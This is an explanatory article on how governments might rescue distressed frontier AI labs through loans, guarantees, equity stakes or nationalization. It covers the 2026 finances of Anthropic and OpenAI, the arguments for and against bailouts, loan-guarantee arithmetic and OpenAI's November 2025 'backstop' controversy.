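# Government rescue of AI labs: bailouts, equity stakes and nationalization

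## What a government rescue of an AI lab would involve

A government rescue of an AI lab is state action that keeps a leading AI developer in business after private lenders and investors have stopped doing so. These developers, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and a few others. No government is publicly known to have rescued one. The idea became a political issue in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure and then walked the remark back. Matthew Scherer recounts the episode in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* and opposes any such help.

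No AI lab has been rescued, so predictions of how a rescue would go have to draw on past rescues of banks, carmakers and nuclear operators, or on proposals that no government has carried out. Understanding either requires some corporate finance vocabulary.

### Distress and the order of payment

A firm is in distress when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or is close to that point. It may be illiquid, meaning that it owns more than it owes but is short of cash, or insolvent, meaning that its debts exceed the value of its assets.

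A hypothetical lab with $60 billion of assets and $40 billion of debts is solvent. If $5 billion of that debt falls due on Friday and the lab has only $2 billion in the bank, it is also illiquid, and a loan fixes the problem. If its assets are instead worth $30 billion, the lab is insolvent, and a loan can't fix that because it adds as much debt as cash. Either the creditors lose $10 billion or somebody gives the lab $10 billion.

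It is hard to tell whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash, and it would probably be harder with a lab. Much of a lab's value lies in its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its staff and hopes of future sales, none of which has a steady market price. A rival may overtake the model within months, and staff can leave. The same news that makes investors stop funding a lab also lowers the value of all three. If a lab ran short of cash, officials would have to guess quickly whether they were lending to a sound company or an insolvent one.

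If a company fails, the law sets the order in which people collect. In the United States, lenders with a claim on specific property, such as a building or computer chips, come first, up to the value of that property. The costs of the bankruptcy itself and a few favoured claims, including some wages and taxes, come next. Ordinary creditors follow, including bondholders and suppliers with unpaid bills. Shareholders take whatever remains, which is usually nothing. They come last because they keep all of the firm's growth in exchange for absorbing the first losses, while lenders earn fixed interest however well the firm does. If shareholders could withdraw their money ahead of the lenders, few people would lend at a modest rate.

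A rescue benefits a lab's creditors first. The insolvent lab in the earlier example has $30 billion of assets and $40 billion of debts. Suppose half of the debt is secured on chips that would actually sell for $20 billion, and there are no legal fees. The secured lenders recover everything, the ordinary creditors divide the remaining $10 billion and get 50 cents on the dollar, and the shareholders get nothing. If the government now gives the lab $10 billion, all of it goes to the ordinary creditors, and the shares are still worth nothing on paper.

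A frontier lab's investors are often also its suppliers. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that chipmakers and cloud companies are among the biggest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, which then spend the money on chips and cloud services. If the lab failed, such a company would be fairly high in the order of payment for its unpaid bills but last for its shares.

A lab can also fail without closing. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, and its creditors often end up owning it. Without a rescue, then, the same lab might continue running the same models under new owners.

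### Bailouts and their instruments

A bailout is government help, on terms the market would not offer, that keeps a distressed firm or industry going. For example, a treasury bails out a lab if it lends to the lab at 5% when private lenders want 15% or will not lend at all. Buying the lab's services at the going price does not count as a bailout, because the agency is then an ordinary customer.

Scherer uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's division of bailouts into overt and covert forms. Overt bailouts include stock purchases and loan guarantees, while covert ones include relief from taxes or other legal obligations. An arranged merger, in which officials press a healthy firm to absorb a failing one, is best classed as covert when the government spends no money and instead helps by, for example, dropping an antitrust objection.

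The cost of open support is easier to see than the cost of covert support. A share purchase has a recorded price and date, while a waived tax shows up only as missing revenue, if it is recorded at all. Covert support for an AI lab could take many forms, such as protection from copyright claims or an exemption from pollution rules for a data center's power plant. The government would not have to call any of these measures a rescue, and a count of AI bailouts that included only loans and share purchases would miss them.

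Overt rescues can be enormous. According to Ramzanali, the US government supplied trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and securities purchases during the 2008 financial crisis. It did so through more than 20 programs that Congress created, in addition to the Federal Reserve's own actions.

In order of rising state control, the main instruments are these:

1. Loan guarantee, or backstop: the government promises to repay a lender if the lab does not.
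2. Loan: the government lends the money itself and can attach conditions that last until the lab repays.
3. Passive shares: the government buys part of the company and leaves the running of it to others, broadly the model of the 2025 US stake in the chipmaker Intel.
4. Golden share: the government holds one special share that lets it veto named decisions, whatever fraction of the company it owns.
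5. Conservatorship: the government takes control of the failing company, while its shares stay in private hands.
6. Full ownership, or nationalization: both the ownership and the control of the company pass to the state.

Governments often add warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so that the public gains if the firm recovers.

The list is ordered by how much formal control the government gains, not by cost. A guarantee on $100 billion of debt exposes taxpayers to far larger losses than a $10 billion share purchase, even though the government spends nothing when it signs. The order can also differ in practice, since a loan with harsh conditions can constrain managers more than a large passive stake.

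The instruments also differ in where the government ranks among claimants if the lab runs out of money. A guarantee transfers the lender's risk to taxpayers. A loan makes the government a creditor, while ordinary shares place it behind all creditors, including cloud companies with unpaid invoices. A guarantee or a loan therefore suits a lab that is short of cash but solvent. An insolvent lab needs new equity or creditors who accept a loss.

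Soft nationalization is the growth of state control over labs through contracts, rules and security requirements, without ownership. It falls outside the list because it requires neither distress nor a purchase. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and that formal nationalization is not close.

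### Which labs could fail

Scherer calls OpenAI and Anthropic "pure play" developers because AI models are their whole business. If the models stop bringing in revenue or investment, the companies have no other business to cover their expenses. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to very profitable companies that earn most of their money from advertising and can absorb a lab's losses in a bad year.

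That protection has limits. Ramzanali notes that the large technology companies have significant cash but have also turned to borrowing. Five of them (Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) planned about $700 billion of capital spending for 2026. If the AI market declined, Ramzanali expects these companies to halt data center construction, lay off workers and pause spending on research and development. A lab inside Google could thus shrink badly without missing a payment. It could not go bankrupt separately from Alphabet, so a bailout in the usual sense would have to go to Alphabet, which would be in trouble only in a far larger crisis. The question of rescue therefore matters most for the two stand-alone companies.

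Both also have unusual governance structures, which would complicate a rescue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Its purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, describes two special kinds of share that carry votes but no right to profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company that the founders organized, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. After reading the first version of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files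 Its S-1* (2026) that the founders, acting together with the employees, can overrule the Trust.

A government that bought every ordinary Anthropic share on the market would hold less than half of the general vote and could not choose most of the board. Its stake would be passive unless it negotiated a new class of share or a change to the company's charter, and a lab about to miss a payment would be in a poor position to refuse.

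OpenAI started as a nonprofit. Since a reorganization in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), called Anthropic's public-benefit duty "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation and said the duty might lead some investors to value the stock lower. Neither arrangement changes the order of payment in bankruptcy, and a lab's mission to benefit humanity doesn't give the public a claim on its assets.

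### The labs' finances in late 2026

Based on public evidence, no frontier lab is in distress as of early December 2026. The evidence about Anthropic is good because the company has had to disclose its finances. There is less evidence about OpenAI, which has not had to do so.

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, draws on the company's explanation to trace the loss to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations.

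Xinhua, in *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. Hardly any of that loss was money spent. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. When the shares gain value, the company owes the noteholders more, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss to this charge, and Mowshowitz says the same of the $80 billion loss in the first half.

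Anthropic's spending commitments are the more serious matter. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. Rijo describes the spending as spread over the next two decades. Most of this is not yet debt, since payment generally comes due when the supplier delivers, but the commitments stay fixed even if revenue falls. If the payments were spread evenly, which they may not be, they would come to about $45 billion a year. Annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. If that fell by half, those payments alone would exceed it.

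Some of the financing is outside the company's own accounts. Forkast reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had arranged $71 billion of chip leases through special purpose vehicles, separate companies that exist to borrow money, buy the chips and rent them to the lab. The chipmaker Broadcom backs roughly $30 billion of that debt. Broadcom, a private firm, already has the role that Friar's remark suggested for the government, and it would be among the first to lose money if the lab stopped paying.

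Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. Nolan puts its liquidity at $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an unused credit line. On November 19 it joined the Nasdaq after an initial public offering of about $81 billion, the largest ever. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a Reuters story that ran in Ya Libnan, also reports a private sale of another $26 billion in shares and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The September liquidity and the two share sales total roughly $250 billion, before fees and the autumn's spending.

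OpenAI's position is weaker. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that third-quarter revenue rose almost 50% from the second quarter to $10 billion, while the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted loss per dollar of revenue did fall, from about $1.50 to $1.09. This measure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it gives the $13.5 billion loss that other outlets reported for the quarter. The two labs' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

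OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. OpenAI disputes the pessimistic interpretation and says that it is "rapidly growing".

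Investors have also become harder to persuade. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to as much as $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Citing the Financial Times, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that about $11 billion had come in by the start of December. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.

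OpenAI can raise $11 billion even in a disappointing round, so it does not need a rescue, but it does need investors to keep funding it. Forlini reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and that one unnamed source says it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Neither figure comes from published accounts. If the $130 billion is all cash and the burn stays level, the money will last nearly three years, to late 2029. OpenAI's own forecast from early 2026, cited by Ramzanali, was for negative cash flow until 2030, so the money would run out slightly too soon even on these generous assumptions. The estimate also leaves out any debts and computing bills that OpenAI has not made public.

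## The case for and against stepping in

If investors stopped funding OpenAI, the US government would have to decide whether the company was worth public money. In a report for the Open Markets Institute, Scherer sorts the arguments used in past rescues into two groups, importance and worthiness, which can serve as tests. A firm meets the importance test if its collapse would badly hurt people outside it, either directly, as Congress feared when it rescued the defense contractor Lockheed in 1971, or by bringing down other firms. It meets the worthiness test if it deserves saving, because it is solvent and merely short of cash or because an event nobody could have foreseen caused its trouble.

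A firm can get help without a good case on either count, as happened, according to Scherer, with Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. That bank and three others with ties to the tech industry failed within weeks of each other, but together they held only 2.5% of the US commercial banking market. Regulators had already seized Silicon Valley Bank when its wealthy depositors persuaded them, over a weekend, to guarantee every deposit. Defenders can reply that the guarantee stopped runs on other banks, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

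### National security and the race with China

The security argument for a rescue is that only a handful of American companies can train frontier models. If those models matter to military power, and if Chinese labs would take the lead once an American lab closed, the country would lose far more than the lab's shareholders would. Friar mentioned the lead over China when she suggested the backstop. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who says the idea "is not as insane as it sounds". He argues that people who call the race existential have little reason to rule out public money.

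Scherer disputes the premise because nearly all the money goes into generative AI (systems that produce text, images and code), which Scherer considers too unreliable for war. Participants in Pentagon-sponsored hackathons in 2023 and 2024 ran into the same errors that consumers see, and the US Navy issued guidance about security weaknesses. After a series of wargames, strategists at the US Army War College concluded that relying on AI agents gives the Army "a glass jaw", because commanders trust flawed outputs. Scherer would have DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund targeted research where generative AI does have military uses.

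This part of Scherer's case is out of date. The report dates from early 2026 and describes generative AI as breaking down on even moderately complex tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluator METR in November 2026, reports that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, but a government would still care a great deal about who has such models. The Army War College's worry may well still hold, since commanders can trust even a capable system too much,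 but a technology that is dangerous to rely on can still be strategically important.

Better models, though, show at most that the United States needs frontier AI. To justify rescuing OpenAI on security grounds, supporters would also have to show that the country would lose something vital if this one company failed while other American labs carried on.

### AI investment and economic growth

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the economic argument on November 24, 2025, when he posted that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, that a reversal would risk recession, and that "We can’t afford to go backwards." In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Scherer calls the post an unmistakable trial balloon for a bailout. Sacks had ruled out a federal bailout earlier in November, and he claimed to be puzzled that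 anyone read the post that way, according to Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, in The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026).

Ramzanali puts AI-related investment's share of US growth even higher than Sacks does, at more than 90% in the first half of 2025. Seven technology companies account for 35% of the stock market, and a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could wipe out over $20 trillion of household wealth, compared with $17 trillion in the 2008 crisis. People spend less when they feel poorer. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, given to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Sarah Myers West estimates that a $1 trillion fall in share prices would reduce consumer spending by about $35 billion. At that rate, a $20 trillion loss would cut spending by $700 billion, a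 little over 2% of US GDP.

Scherer answers that later data show AI adding little, if anything, to GDP in 2025. Imports probably explain part of the disagreement. GDP counts only what a country produces at home, so when an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, the purchase is added as investment and subtracted as an import. Estimates that count only investment therefore overstate AI's contribution.

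A rescue could also do only a limited amount for growth, because growth measures change. If yearly AI spending rises from $400 billion to $700 billion, it adds $300 billion to demand. If a rescue then keeps spending at $700 billion, it adds nothing to growth the following year. Preventing a fall back to $400 billion would have some value in a recession, but it would not restore the boom's contribution to growth.

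Saving jobs was a large part of the argument for rescuing the carmakers in 2009, but it is a weaker reason to rescue AI labs. Scherer points out that Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors alone did in 2008. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees when Scherer wrote. Construction workers and suppliers also depend on AI spending, but a government can help them without paying a lab's creditors. Scherer would spend the money on workers, pension savers and households facing higher utility bills.

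### How one failure could spread

Contagion is the best of the three importance arguments, and some of the people who explain it most fully oppose a bailout. The argument starts with circular financing, in which some of a lab's investors are also its suppliers. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are among OpenAI's largest investors and its largest suppliers. Myers West lists OpenAI commitments of $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips.

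Ramzanali traces what would happen if OpenAI got into trouble. It would spend less with cloud companies, which would then buy fewer chips, so chipmakers' revenue would fall too. Suppliers that had invested in OpenAI would also see their shares in it lose value. Microsoft could survive that. Oracle, whose credit rating was just above junk in early 2026, would find it harder. So would CoreWeave, which had $14 billion of debt, nearly a third of it due within the year, and 2025 revenue of only $5 billion.

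The losses would then reach lenders, and it would be hard to tell which ones. Much of the debt is in special purpose vehicles like those that Anthropic uses for its chip leases. To build a data center in Louisiana, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company, which took out loans backed by a purchase commitment from Meta. The $27 billion cost does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Ramzanali estimates such hidden debt at $120 billion or more across the industry.

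Guarantees tie the firms together further. Two infrastructure companies, Hut 8 and Fluidstack, are building an $8 billion data center for Anthropic. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs provide the financing, and Google guarantees it. Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so if Anthropic failed, Google could lose money as a shareholder, a supplier and a guarantor.

Private credit exposes the general public to losses on AI lending, because private credit funds get much of their money from pension funds and insurers. These funds lend to companies directly, outside the banks and the public bond market. Scherer cites a projection that they will supply about $800 billion for AI data centers over three years. New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans have invested in a Blue Owl fund that, according to Myers West, helped to finance the Louisiana site. Chip-rental companies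 have borrowed more than $20 billion against their chips. If several of them defaulted together, their lenders would all be trying to sell used chips at the same time, to few buyers.

Banks have ties to private credit funds as well. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in May 2026 that a withdrawal of private credit could spread trouble through the financial system. The size of the losses would determine which of Ramzanali's two scenarios followed. In a sectoral bust like that of 2000, when Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs and the Nasdaq fell by 80%, the technology industry suffers most of the harm. In an economy-wide crash like that of 2008, when nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs, lenders take heavy losses and stop lending to healthy businesses too.

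A bank run spreads much faster than trouble at an AI lab would. A bank lends out its depositors' money for years but promises to return it on demand. Once depositors doubt the bank, each does best by withdrawing before the others, and together they can sink a sound bank within a day. Nobody can demand money back from OpenAI in this way, because its suppliers have contracts that last for years and its shareholders can get out only by finding a buyer. Trouble would spread through missed payments and cancelled orders, probably over weeks or months, so officials would have more time than they had with Silicon Valley Bank.

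Private credit funds are more like banks, because their investors can ask for their money back early. In the Capitol Forum call, Scherer compares the recent wave of such requests to a bank run. But a fund can limit withdrawals, as Blue Owl has done. The limit keeps the fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but it locks up investors' money and may frighten investors in other funds.

Scherer argues in the report that AI companies pose no real risk of contagion, since they hold no household deposits and make no loans to small businesses. In the call, Scherer conceded that if private credit firms started failing, the trouble "could easily spread to the full financial system". The two positions are compatible only if officials can protect the financial system without saving the labs. Scherer thinks they can, by letting the labs go bankrupt and safely winding up failing financial firms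 under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 crisis. But Scherer also says both Trump administrations have weakened that law, and it was already in force when regulators rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. Ramzanali would refuse bailouts to the affected financial firms as well as to the labs, and refusing the financial firms would be the hardest part of the no-bailout position to maintain in a severe crash.

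### What could move to other labs

A lab's closure matters less if other companies can take on its staff, computers and model weights. Staff can move fastest. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023, almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft. Albergotti argues that tech companies are groups of talented people, and that a company's failure "usefully scatters them". A lab's rented computers belong to cloud companies, which can rent them to somebody else. Its model weights are files that a bankruptcy court can sell. Sacks has made a similar argument about whole firms, saying that the United States has at least five major frontier developers and that if one fails, others will take its place.

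Some of a lab's value would be lost if it failed and its assets were sold. Customers who have built products around its models would have to test replacements. A buyer might get the weights but few of the people who know the models' flaws.

Substitution also depends on why the lab failed. If OpenAI failed through its own mistakes, healthy rivals would hire its researchers and rent its computers. If it failed because investors lost faith in AI, its rivals would be short of money too, and many of the researchers would leave the field. The events of 2023 are weak evidence about the second case, because Microsoft offered jobs during a boom and hardly anyone had to take one, since Altman returned within days.

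In a slump, the companies with enough money to absorb a failed lab would be ones like Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Scherer wants regulators to block fire sales to them, because the sales would concentrate AI in even fewer hands and amount to covert bailouts. That is consistent with the rest of the report, but it weakens the case for letting a lab fail, because fewer buyers could take over the weights and computers.

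### Whether a lab would deserve saving

Scherer argues that officials deciding whether a company is worth rescuing should judge its solvency by what its assets would sell for today, not by what they might be worth after a recovery. A large part of the reason is that AI chips last less than ten years, and new models make them lose value even sooner. Railroad tracks and fiber-optic cables last for decades, so they stayed useful after the investors who paid for them went bust. A rescued AI company might need another rescue within a few years. Scherer also notes that the Federal Reserve took more than a decade to sell the assets it acquired in the 2008 rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, and earned about 1% a year on them, less than inflation.

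Governments consider rescues during panics, when almost everything sells badly, so many companies that would have recovered would not meet this standard. It is also easier to apply to chips than to model weights and staff, which are hard to price at any time.

Scherer's evidence on profits is also out of date. The report treats generative AI as a business with no clear path to profit, but Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 before returning to a loss. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue and too many computing contracts could plausibly still be a sound business. Scherer's doubts apply more strongly to OpenAI, which was still losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

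The companies would find it harder to argue that they weren't at fault. Scherer expects them to blame construction delays, regulators, Chinese competitors and customers who don't know how to use AI, all of which they could have foreseen. A war or a recession that began outside the industry would give them a better excuse. But a rescue can fail even when the companies have a good excuse. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress gave the airlines a $15 billion package, and four large carriers still filed for bankruptcy within about four years.

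### Bankruptcy instead of rescue

Scherer instead recommends ordinary Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Once a lab files, its creditors must stop collecting debts and seizing property, and the lab can drop contracts it no longer wants. A supplier whose contract is dropped can claim damages, but its claim ranks with those of other ordinary creditors, and it may recover only part of what the contract was worth. For a lab with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's, the ability to drop contracts could matter more than relief from its loans. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis stress in The American Prospect that bankruptcy wipes out the existing shareholders while the data centers and intellectual property survive.

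Chapter 11 works badly for a large bank, because it would freeze money that the bank's customers need to pay their bills. A lab doesn't hold its customers' money, but it would need new loans to pay its staff and its computing bills throughout the case. If bankruptcy halved OpenAI's expected cash burn of $45 billion a year, the company would still need to raise nearly $2 billion a month. General Motors and Chrysler got through bankruptcy within weeks in 2009, but the government lent them the money to keep operating, as part of a rescue that cost $80 billion in total. If an AI crash drove away private lenders, a lab might also need a bailout to get through bankruptcy.

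A slow bankruptcy would hurt a lab more than most companies, because employees whose shares had become worthless could leave for a rival the same week. Economists including Joseph Stiglitz have proposed "speed bankruptcy" for financial firms, in which ownership passes from shareholders to creditors overnight. This would save a lab time, but its new owners would still have to cover its losses. Any form of bankruptcy would also shift losses to suppliers, because each computing contract the lab dropped would leave a supplier with an empty data center and, in many cases, a loan to repay.

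Ramzanali suggests that governments could at this point buy stranded data centers cheaply from bankrupt owners and turn them into a public cloud for researchers. Creditors would receive only what the buildings and chips fetched at auction.

### The no-bailout campaigns and their opponents

Opposition to a bailout crosses party lines. Quartz noted that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the Trump White House had both ruled one out. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis argue mainly from politics, pointing out that the 2008 bank rescue was deeply unpopular and that nearly half of Americans wrongly believed it had started under President Obama. The Revolving Door Project urged Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances in its November 20 release, *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). The AI Now Institute, Myers West's organization,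 similarly asks Congress to announce its refusal in advance in *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail*. Scherer adds the moral hazard argument that every bailout encourages more risk-taking.

It is easier for a government to say it won't rescue companies than to stick to that. According to Scherer, anger over the Bear Stearns rescue was central to the decision to let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, fail on September 15, 2008. The Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

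Myers West says an AI bailout has arguably begun. Her examples include federal land for data centers and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) applies the word "bailout" to President Trump's intervention to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. The loan and the land are subsidies and may well encourage companies to overbuild, but neither Microsoft nor Nvidia was in distress. If every favor to the industry counts as a bailout, voters will struggle to tell whether a politician has broken a promise not to provide one.

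The campaigners also disagree about who should pay. Senator Bernie Sanders told Common Dreams that "Big Tech oligarchs" should bail out failed AI companies. If they did so by buying those companies, they would create the concentration Scherer wants to prevent.

Free-market critics also oppose rescuing AI labs, but for different reasons. The Cato Institute (2026) compares AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996 and asks what would have happened if the government had chosen Yahoo or MySpace as the winner and invested in it. Two of the institute's researchers, Huddleston and DeHaven, argue in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that the greater danger is the government having the power to pick winners at all. Scherer would combine refusing a rescue with tighter financial disclosure, blocked mergers and cloud services run as a public utility, while Huddleston and DeHaven want voluntary frameworks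 and a government that stays out of the market.

Others think the labs are too valuable to the public to let fail. A lab may create far more value than it can charge for, so its profits may understate its worth to the public. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis suggest that customers switching to cheaper Chinese models could set off a crash, which might bankrupt an American lab even though its models were useful to millions of people. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) treats market failure as grounds for public ownership. But if cheaper models had bankrupted a lab, most of its users would already have a substitute. The case for saving it would then depend on what the substitutes could not provide, such as the most advanced capabilities or a supplier under American control.

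## Loan guarantees for AI data centers

If the US government decided to support an AI lab, a loan guarantee would probably be the easiest instrument to approve, because the Treasury pays nothing unless the borrower defaults. It is also what Friar meant by a "backstop".

### How a guarantee cuts the cost of borrowing

A lender sets its interest rate to cover what it could earn on a safe loan, the losses it expects from defaults, and extra compensation for the risk that losses exceed that. Suppose an AI company wants to borrow $100 billion for data centers when safe loans pay 5%. Lenders think the company has a 5% chance of defaulting in any year and that a default would cost them 60% of their money. They therefore expect to lose $3 a year on every $100 lent, and need to charge about 8% to match the return on safe loans. They ask for 9% because their estimates may be wrong and because the company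 would most likely default in a slump, when lenders have other losses too.

If the government guarantees the debt, the lenders lose money only if the United States fails to pay, so they accept about 5%. The company's interest bill falls from $9 billion a year to $5 billion. The government takes over the risk, at an expected yearly cost of:

probability of default × share lost × amount guaranteed = 0.05 × 0.60 × $100 billion = $3 billion

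The guarantee saves the company $4 billion a year, and the government expects to lose $3 billion a year on it. The $1 billion difference is the extra return private lenders wanted for bearing the risk, which taxpayers now bear without that return. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the federal budget counts a guarantee's expected losses but not this extra return, so guarantees look cheaper in the budget than they would to a private insurer. The government could charge the company a fee of $3 billion a year. It would then break even on average, and the company would still save $1 billion a year.

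The $3 billion is an average. With a single borrower, the government would pay nothing in most years and lose $60 billion in the year of a default. At a 5% yearly risk, the chance of a default within ten years is about 40%. Spreading the guarantee over many companies may not even out the losses, because the companies could fail for related reasons. Data center owners depend on the same few tenants, and circular financing ties those tenants to their suppliers.

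The inputs are also guesses. No frontier lab is known to have defaulted, so officials have no record on which to base the 5% chance of default, and the share lost depends on what used chips would sell for. If the chance of default were really 10% and the share lost 80%, the expected cost would be $8 billion a year, and a government charging $3 billion would be charging $5 billion too little.

A guarantee also lets a company borrow more for each dollar of its own that it invests. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders might provide $7 billion and make the owner put in $3 billion, so that the building and its chips could lose 30% of their value before the lenders lost anything. Lenders with a guarantee don't need that cushion and might provide $9 billion. The owner's $3 billion can then cover its share of three data centers, with $27 billion of debt instead of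 $7 billion.

If data centers then lose 30% of their value, the owner of the single unguaranteed one loses $3 billion and the lenders lose nothing. The three guaranteed ones are worth $21 billion against $27 billion of debt, so their owner also loses $3 billion and the government has to cover the $6 billion shortfall. The owner with guaranteed debt also has more reason to take risks.

### OpenAI's requests and the November 2025 dispute

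OpenAI had been asking for federal help for months before Friar spoke. In a March 2025 submission, it recommended "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, according to a letter to Altman from Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. On October 27, 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent a longer list of requests to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane wrote mainly about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and Lehane wanted a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year.

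Several of the requests involved federal money. Lehane asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to cover grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers. He also asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to help manufacturers expand, especially where China was distorting the market, as in copper, electrical steel and rare earths. He suggested federal loans and grants for power lines and proposed a national reserve of copper and other raw materials. Lehane did not ask for guarantees on OpenAI's own data centers. The word "backstop" in the letter refers to a federal regulator's authority to approve power lines that states have held up.

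Friar went further at a Wall Street Journal event on November 5, where she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly." According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), Friar gave the uncertain lifespan of AI data centers as a reason for the idea and said guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing". By the arithmetic above, OpenAI and its investors could then borrow more, and at lower rates. The uncertain lifespan would also make such a guarantee expensive, since chips that lose their value quickly would leave the guarantor with little to sell if the borrower defaulted.

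Friar soon retracted the idea on LinkedIn, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that American strength in technology requires industrial capacity, which government and business must build together. This explanation fits Lehane's letter better than it fits her own remarks about data centers and the cost of financing.

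Altman followed on November 6 with a post on X, writing that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that the only guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for building chip factories in the United States. He also suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, as long as they kept the profits.

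Sacks ruled out a federal bailout the same day but said the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier to obtain. On November 7, Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted unnamed officials as saying the administration had no plans to consider a backstop.

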